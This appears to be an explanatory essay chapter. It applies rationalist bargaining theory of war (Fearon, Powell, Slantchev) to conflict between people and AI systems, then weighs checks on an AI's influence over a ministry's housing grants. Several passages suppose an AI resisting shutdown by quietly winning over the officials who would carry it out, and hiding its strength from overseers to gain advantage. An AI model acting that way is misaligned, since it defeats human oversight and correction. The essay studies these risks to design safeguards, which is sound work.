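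By 1914 German generals were worried about Russia's growing strength. Roads to the Great War (2021) reproduces an account of a conversation shortly before the war with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff. Moltke expected Russia to finish arming in two or three years, and he didn't know how Germany could cope after that. He wanted a war soon, while Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. His case for war relied on a forecast that nobody could check. Russia's army fell apart in 1917, around the time he had expected it to be too strong to fight, though three years of war contributed heavily to its collapse.

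### When a deal is possible

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out when such a disagreement could lead rational leaders to fight. Wars are expensive, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Suppose two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

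Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to people and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a convenient version in which war destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with probability p, it will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and people will accept any share of at least (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI's share in a peaceful deal must therefore lie between

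p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With even chances and 20% destroyed, that is between 0.40 and 0.60. As long as the two sides agree about p, the width of this range is d, the amount that war would destroy.

People and the AI may disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose people put their own chance at 0.9 and the AI puts its own at 0.5. People then demand 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the AI demands 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These demands add up to 1.12, but there is only 1 to divide, so there is no deal both would accept.

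| People's estimate of their own chance | AI's estimate of its own chance | Total demanded | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.12 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.12 | No |

In general, a deal is possible only if

people's estimate + AI's estimate ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − d)

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the limit is 1.25, so the two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still settle. If it would destroy half, the limit is 2, and a deal exists even when each side is certain of winning. If it would destroy only 5%, the limit is about 1.05, and a slight disagreement is enough to rule out a deal. An attempt to switch off the ministry's system might destroy very little, so overconfidence could lead to that kind of clash more easily than to a war.

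The result is the same whichever side is mistaken. If the true odds are even, then in the 0.9 and 0.5 case the AI has judged them correctly and people have not, but there is still no deal.

### Why the two sides don't just compare notes

Fearon thought Blainey's explanation was incomplete. Two rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, and each should treat the other's confidence as a sign that it may have missed something itself. Their disagreement can last only if at least one of them has private information and a reason not to share it.

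Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did. It repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians refused because they didn't believe Japan would dare to fight. The Japanese couldn't correct this mistake by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

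War can also break out when neither side has misjudged the odds. Suppose the AI knows whether it is weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 chance, but people think the two are equally likely. War again destroys 20% of what is at stake, and people can make one final offer. An offer of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 would satisfy either kind of AI and leave people with 0.44. An offer of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 would satisfy only a weak AI and leave people with 0.76. A strong AI would fight, and that war is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to people. The lower offer therefore gives people 0.5 on average, so they will choose it if they want the largest average share, even though it carries a 50% chance of war.

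average result of the low offer = 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.50

This is more than 0.44, so people do best by making the low offer and accepting a 50% chance of war. They would make the higher offer only if they thought the AI was at least 62% likely to be strong. Powell calls this a trade-off between risk and return. Uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting can have the same effect.

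But more information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that British leaders were unsure for years what would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they had a clearer idea of his demands and were certain they would not accept them.

### Estimating the strength of AI

Goldstein gives several reasons why people would find it unusually hard to judge their chances against AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a war. There has never been a war between people and AI, and the fighting might be over information or control of the internet, where armies have little experience. Weapons that work on people may not work on software. AI systems also make decisions far faster than people do, behave unpredictably in new situations, and find their own methods during training, which engineers can't identify by inspecting the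 finished model.

Difficulty in estimating who would win would not by itself rule out a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure and still settle on similar odds. Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, partly because AI systems may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways and partly because many people will think of AI as an obedient tool. Someone who thinks of AI that way puts the human chance of winning at 1. If conflict would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a deal is then possible only if the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.25 or less.

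Influence is harder to estimate than weapons. An inspector can count missiles, but counting an AI system's users doesn't show how many would side with it, and the users may not know until they have to choose. People can also overlook influence because the opinions it produces feel like their own. The value of influence in a conflict depends on a few people in particular posts, who have good reasons to keep quiet about their loyalties. Overseers have the most difficulty estimating a system's influence when much of their information about it comes from the system itself.

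Suppose, as before, that shutting down the ministry's system takes three people. The officials planning it expect an 86% chance of success, but the system has influenced all three people, so the true chance is 34%. If the system had aims of its own and knew this, it would put its chance of surviving at 66%. The two estimates add up to 1.52, above the limit of 1.25, so neither side would accept the other's terms. Fearon notes that the same logic explains why some people go to court when they could settle.

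If the officials had known the true odds, they could have reached a deal, but it would have left them with only 27% to 47% of what the two sides were fighting over. Accurate beliefs help prevent conflict but don't restore the influence that people have already lost, so someone who cares mostly about human control may consider such a deal a defeat.

### Looking strong and looking weak

An actor that seems stronger than it is can get better terms. If the AI and people are equally likely to win a conflict, the AI's share in a deal is at most 0.60. If the AI convinced people that they had only a 0.2 chance of winning, they would settle for 0.16, and the AI could get as much as 0.84. Seeming stronger might also attract the kind of followers Hobbes described.

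Opponents discount each other's claims because each can gain by bluffing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Fearon shows that in his basic model, a claim that requires no sacrifice or risk gives an opponent no information, since a weak country would make it too. A believable signal requires a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined actor would not accept, such as mobilising an army, and such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

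An AI system could prove its strength by breaking into a well-protected network. This would be far more convincing than claiming to be strong, but it would also give its overseers good reason to shut it down. A system that needed people's goodwill, or could not yet survive a shutdown, would probably do better to look harmless.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines why a strong country might hide its strength even when showing it could prevent a war. In 1950 China wanted to keep American troops from conquering North Korea, and it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers there. They marched over mountain roads and hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command, which had more than 440,000 troops, estimated that it faced at most 70,000 Chinese. It attacked on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated the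 offensive. Revealing the Chinese army might have deterred the Americans, but it would also have given them a target and time to prepare.

Slantchev's explanation is that a strong actor wants its opponent to think it strong during negotiations and weak if fighting breaks out. It may therefore make the modest demands of a weak one, giving up a better deal in return for an unprepared enemy. A simple version with invented figures shows how this could work for AI. Suppose people can prepare for a conflict by training staff to work without the AI and rehearsing a shutdown, at a cost of 0.10 of what is at stake. Preparation cuts a weak AI's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.15 and a strong one's from 0.70 to 0.45. If q is the probability that the AI is strong, preparing is worthwhile when

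0.25 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) > 0.10

or when q is above 25%. A strong AI that kept people's estimate below 25% would go into a conflict with a 0.70 chance of winning instead of 0.45. If preparation cost less than 0.05, people would prepare whatever they believed, and the AI would gain nothing by pretending.

The lack of any show of strength is therefore poor evidence that an AI system is weak. The system could also impress its followers in private conversations while seeming unremarkable to the officials who test it.

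### Fighting before the balance shifts

Moltke was driven more by fear of the future than by a misjudgment of the present. Fearon shows that such fears can make war rational even when both sides agree on the odds of victory, because the rising side can't commit to being generous later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

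Suppose people and AI divide something worth 1 this year and the same again next year. A war this year would settle both years and destroy 20% of everything. People have a 0.8 chance of winning now but expect only a 0.3 chance next year, when the AI will offer them just enough to keep them from fighting. Even if the AI let them have everything this year,

value of fighting now = 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28

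value of peace = 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24

So people would do better to fight. If they expected their chance to fall only to 0.4, peace would be worth 1.32 and the AI could offer them enough to prevent a war. The break-even point between fighting and peace is 0.35. People act on their own estimates, so an exaggerated forecast of AI progress could lead to war as easily as an accurate one.

People in this example fear the terms they would have to accept next year, not an attack, and Fearon considers this the real motive for preventive war. The same reasoning applies to influence. If officials can still manage without the ministry's system but expect to lose that ability, they have a reason to cancel the contract now, even if the advice is excellent and nobody expects the system to do anything hostile. Fearon adds that a rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength.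 Here, the developer could offer to pay for a team that keeps reading files by hand.

Goldstein thinks AI is especially likely to cause such shifts in power because its abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because they leave little time to adjust a bargain. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who gave up their off-switch.

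Speed creates another danger if it gives an advantage to whoever acts first. Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning if it acts first and a 0.3 chance if people do. By Fearon's reasoning, a peaceful deal is stable only if this gap of 0.3 is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If each side's costs are 0.1, the total is only 0.2, so under any deal at least one side will be tempted to strike. Fearon doubts that this temptation often causes a war by itself, even in 1914, but it leaves less room for agreement on everything else.

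Secrecy makes conflict more likely. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) found that peace holds in their model when everyone can see whether a country is arming, because the threat of a preventive strike deters the country from doing so. When a country can arm unseen, its rivals may strike without conclusive evidence. They applied the theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. An AI developer that hides its progress could likewise lead rivals to attack it, or its country, without conclusive evidence.

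### Reassurance between the United States and China

Governments may also come into conflict over what they believe AI will do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive American advantage from AI is clearly possible, but say that a rival expecting one might attack to prevent it. A rival might also blame the American government for what a private company can do. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

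Patell and Guest propose that the United States show restraint, which means convincing rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They identify two obstacles. The consequences that deter a country from breaking a promise today may seem minor once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds, once they have that much power. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it.

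Uncertainty makes the task easier. A rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. If it gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it, then

chance of the worst outcome = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

A rival that would risk war only if the total were above 10% might attack. If American reassurance cut the last figure to 20%, the total would fall to 5% and the rival would hold back, even though it still didn't fully trust the United States. Patell and Guest discuss several measures, including public commitments and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI models should behave. Measures that would make an attack nearly impossible would reassure rivals more, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

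The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the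 talks included this.

These statements are weak signals by Fearon's standard, because either government could make them whatever it intended and lose little by breaking them. The incident channel may be more useful. If an AI system accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation that China could check could keep it from treating the incident as an American attack. But China might not believe the explanation. The diplomats of 1914 could also talk to one another, but they had trouble believing what they heard.

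The reported agreement on military decisions also does little to limit AI's non-material power. An officer who approves a strike after reading only an AI system's summary has been involved in the decision, so the two countries could comply with the agreement while AI determined most of what their officers decided.

### Where the model may not apply

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but AI systems belong to rival companies and countries, and a deal with one system might not bind its next version. Goldstein replies that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war, since loosely coordinated groups have often fought civil wars. That may be right, but the lack of a government would make peace harder, because nobody could make a deal for the AI side and be sure it would comply. Humans would also be divided. Some would support the AI, and leaders might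 gain from a war that harmed others, for example by blaming AI for unemployment.

The model also assumes that both sides calculate sensibly. Blainey attributed much of the confidence that precedes wars to moods, which Fearon's account deliberately leaves out. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. If so, the model is better at identifying dangerous situations than at predicting which of them will lead to war.

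AI systems might be better than governments at avoiding war. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that they could let opponents inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor designed to keep a treaty. But AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could do either. They might also commit to incompatible demands, or become spiteful through training that rewarded them for beating opponents. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could increase the damage by encouraging actors to make threats and carry them out.

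If war did break out, people and AI might struggle to limit it. Human enemies have often spared each other's civilians or refrained from using gas, partly because each had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With those figures, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and they would have no earlier wars between people and AI to base that belief on.

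Goldstein limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power. A much weaker system would pose little threat, and a much stronger one would have no need to bargain. The ministry's system could not fight anyone by itself. It could bargain only if people would act for it or can't manage without it. Mohseni's model of what each side can withhold probably describes that situation better than a model of war.

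Persuasion poses a deeper problem for the bargaining model, which assumes that each side knows what it wants and is unsure only of the odds. A persuasive AI system could change how much people care about the outcome, as well as their estimate of those odds. If the minister came to think that steering the housing grants was a tedious job best left to software, the system would get everything it might have fought for, and there would be no conflict for the model to explain.

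## Choosing checks on non-material power

Checks on an AI system's influence have to work even when nobody thinks anything is wrong. A minister who has come to find housing grants tedious, for example, won't fight to keep control of them. The checks also have to suit the kind of influence. A warning about persuasion doesn't reveal an option that the system left out, and a second adviser is little use to officials who can no longer assess a file themselves.

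### Labels, warnings and disclosed instructions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether knowing this protects people, in an experiment run the week before. 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

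Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of each group, including the one with no label, realised they had been talking to an AI system, so the label gave them almost no new information.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail on written messages, where readers have fewer clues about the author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a short argument about a policy. An AI model wrote all the arguments, but the researchers attributed them to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels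 had no significant effect on their opinions, on how accurate they thought the argument was, or on whether they would share it. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the researchers collected the data in 2024 and chose issues that were not very polarising.

Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But those people were rating the arguments, and an argument can influence someone who rates it poorly.

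A warning works better than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the first about housing policy and the second covering 15 political questions. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read that these models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Overall, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37 to 60%. Measured in points, the average reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale.

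Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the model would argue. The warning and this information together reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. That difference could easily be due to chance. So a general warning might protect people about as well as publishing a chatbot's instructions, though neither team compared the two directly.

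If so, the general warning has the practical advantage that the ministry can issue it without the developer's help. Disclosing instructions also reveals only persuasion that somebody ordered. If the ministry's system developed a preference for repairs during training, the developer could truthfully publish an instruction to treat repairs and new building even-handedly, and officials would still not know about the preference.

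Warnings have drawbacks too. They could weaken sound arguments along with misleading ones, and Orchinik and Rand did not show that participants became better at telling them apart. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could have been due to chance. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. A campaign that published its real instructions would therefore be judged more harshly, which would give dishonest campaigns a reason to publish misleading ones unless an auditor could compare the two. The effect may also wear off as people get used to such notices.

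Warnings also do not work everywhere. In the shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels were not enough to make a chatbot's persuasion clear to customers. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Warnings also made no difference to people who wrote with a biased assistant. They may therefore not help ministry officials who edit the system's drafts, since these officials resemble those writers more than they resemble people in a debate.

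### Advisers that share their mistakes

A second AI system from another developer may mention an option the first left out. But if both learned from similar text, they can make the same mistakes, and officials may trust their agreement too much.

Suppose each system gives the wrong answer to 20% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether repairing a block of flats would cost less than replacing it. If their mistakes are unrelated, two systems are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If half of each system's mistakes instead come from the same outdated building costs in the training text, those shared mistakes make all the systems wrong together in 10% of cases. In the remaining 90%, each is independently wrong one time in nine, which keeps its total error rate at 20%.

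both wrong = 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² = 11%

| Number of systems | All wrong, unrelated mistakes | Right when they all agree, unrelated mistakes | All wrong, half of mistakes shared | Right when they all agree, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 94% | 11% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98% | 10% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% | 10% | 83% |

When AI systems share mistakes, adding more of them barely reduces the risk that all are wrong, and it makes unanimous agreement slightly less reliable. Each added system might break a correct agreement with a mistake of its own, but a shared mistake always produces agreement. An official who sees five systems agree would probably feel almost certain that they are right, although the chance that they are wrong is about one in six.

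Before buying a second system, the ministry can check whether the two share a source of error by giving both the same 100 questions with known answers. If each gets 20 wrong, they should both miss about 4 of the same questions by chance. If they both miss 11 of the same questions, they probably share a source of error, and the ministry would do better to spend the money on an adviser with different information.

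Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend keeping open-source, public and private AI development in competition. This might help if a public model were trained on data that commercial models lacked, such as building inspections and tenants' complaints. A surveyor who visits the flats would also have different information. However, consulting more advisers takes longer, and officials may follow whichever one they already agree with. The ministry could limit this by deciding in advance how to handle disagreements between advisers, for example by having a surveyor inspect the building.

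### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, a law adopted in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5. It left the ban on manipulation in place.

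The condition about what people would otherwise have decided is close to Dahl's measure of power and just as hard to prove. A town that sued over a lost grant would have to show what officials would have chosen without the system, which it could hardly do unless the ministry had kept logs and made its own comparisons.

The ban usefully covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims, but a court might not treat a slant that nobody chose as a purposefully manipulative technique. The threshold of significant harm leaves another gap, because a slight slant that took a little money from each of 40 towns could redirect a large part of the budget without significantly harming any one town. A lower threshold would cover more of these cases, but might also catch ordinary advertising and legitimate advice. Article 5 is therefore more useful against a supplier that deliberately deceives officials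 than against the slow, unintended influence that seems more likely in the ministry.

### What developers commit themselves to

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that this could reasonably contribute to severe, large-scale harm. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

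Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases such a model to the public. The framework doesn't require this before the company uses the model internally, and it treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. It therefore covers an election-interference campaign better than a summary that the model slants without being told to. The company recommends only moderately strict security for these models, partly because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable if people notice the harm, but slow changes are harder to notice.

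frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's safety summary for that model, which lists the significant thresholds the company could not rule out that the model was approaching. They concern cyberattacks, biological threats and evading oversight. Manipulation is not on the list, so the company presumably thought the model was further from that level.

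In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to track the most severe risks, and rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

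Monitoring is a sensible way to find a network of fake accounts, because it leaves a pattern across many conversations. Monitoring is less likely to catch a housing summary that mentions rent and leaves out damp, because the summary looks like ordinary work and the developer doesn't know what was in the files. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A new version could restore a threshold for persuasion, although the rewrite followed concerns about cybersecurity.

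In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which contains its rules for model behaviour, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is the closest of these to Lukes's concern about shaping what people want. Critics can hold the company to it even when users are happy with how a model has influenced them.

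But the five values can conflict. The document is founded on faithfulness to human intent, but a campaign may intend to change voters' minds without their noticing. OpenAI also expects more capable models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. That may help in situations nobody foresaw, but an outsider will find it harder to check a model's judgement than its compliance with a precise rule. The document gives the ministry a good basis for questioning the supplier, but it isn't evidence that the system treats repairs and new building fairly.

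### Divided powers and an index

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society. They propose dividing power over AI the way constitutions divide power over government, with some controls given to communities and users and others to central institutions.

| Proposal | What it could mean for housing grants | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Communities can refuse an AI system | A town can ask for a human assessor | The human takes a year longer, so no town asks |
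| People can override the system in high-stakes matters | Officials can reject any recommendation | Officials approve almost everything |
| The system's authority expires unless someone renews it | Parliament votes on the system every two years | Renewal becomes a formality |
| An independent body can demand records | Inspectors can see complete files and logs | The inspectors ask the same system to summarise them |
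| Some decisions are closed to AI | Only a person may decide to demolish homes | The person signs what the system drafted |
| The state has AI systems of its own | A public system checks the supplier's work | It learned from the same text |

These proposals don't require proof that a system manipulated anyone, which is a considerable advantage over Article 5. The authority to use a system can expire whether or not the system has done harm. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also suggest setting conditions in advance that trigger a review, so that a review can begin before people agree there is a problem. To avoid "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall, they want central bodies to be small and have real authority. They limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, where courts and regulators can already restrain the powerful.

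Knowing whether power is shifting requires measuring it. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking the power that universities, civil society, technology companies and governments have over one another because of AI. It describes each relationship by Dahl's base, means, scope and amount, along with the costs to each side, instead of reducing it to one number. Experts from all four groups would settle the details through repeated anonymous surveys, to keep prominent participants from dominating.

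The paper proposes a design for the index but contains no measurements. The index would cover only the power of people and organisations. It might show that a developer had gained power over housing ministries, but it would not separate the developer's power from that of a system whose slant the developer had never noticed. Experts could also overlook influence that nobody in their own group had detected. The ministry could still use the entry for costs by recording each year how long it could process grants without its supplier and what switching suppliers would cost.

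### A choice for the ministry

No single check covers every kind of non-material power, and adopting all of them would leave a ministry too little time for its work on housing. The following selection would be reasonable.

| Problem | Check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's arguments change officials' minds | A general warning, and a note of each official's own view before reading the advice | A few minutes per file | Officials may stop noticing the warning |
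| The system leaves out options | A second list for large grants, from people with different information | Delay | Both lists may have the same gap |
| Officials know only what the supplier tells them | An outside audit and a random sample of complete files | Fees and staff time | The audit may miss too many faults |
| Officials can no longer work without the system | A team that decides some grants by hand | Salaries | A later minister may cut the team to save money |
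| Nobody reconsiders the system | Its authority expires after two years | Preparing for a possible replacement | Renewal may become automatic |

If the ministry could have only one of these, it should choose the team. Only people who can read files without AI can write the second list, judge the auditor's findings and take over when the system's authority expires. Suppose the ministry decides on 100 large grant applications a year and assigns 20 of them, chosen at random, to officials who work without AI. If each application takes five working days, the work takes 100 days a year, about half of one official's time.

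In the first year, comparing those 20 decisions with the other 80 would reveal only a very large slant, because the margin of error is about 25 percentage points. After five years, the margin would be about 11 points. The team's main benefit is therefore that the ministry keeps the skill, with the comparison as a secondary benefit.

The audit should come next, provided the auditor can show that it catches enough faults in systems already known to be bad. A weak audit could do harm by making officials feel safe. The warning takes so little effort that it is worth having even if it helps only with open argument and not with drafts. The note of each official's own view may help more with drafts, because the official can compare them with it.

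Labeling the system as AI would add nothing in an office where everyone already knows that. The ministry should not add a second AI system as a check until it has tested whether that system makes different mistakes from the first. Article 5 and the supplier's own promises are useful if something goes badly wrong, but the ministry can't carry out either of these checks itself.

Finally, the minister, the contract manager and the auditor should each be able to suspend the system alone, so that it can't stay in use just because one of them has come to favour it. This makes mistaken suspensions more likely. If each of the three has a 2% chance of suspending it wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

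1 − 0.98³ = 6%

or about once in 17 years. With a team that can still process urgent grants by hand, that would be an inconvenience. Without one, every official would know that suspending the system meant stopping payments to the towns, and would have good reason to leave it running.
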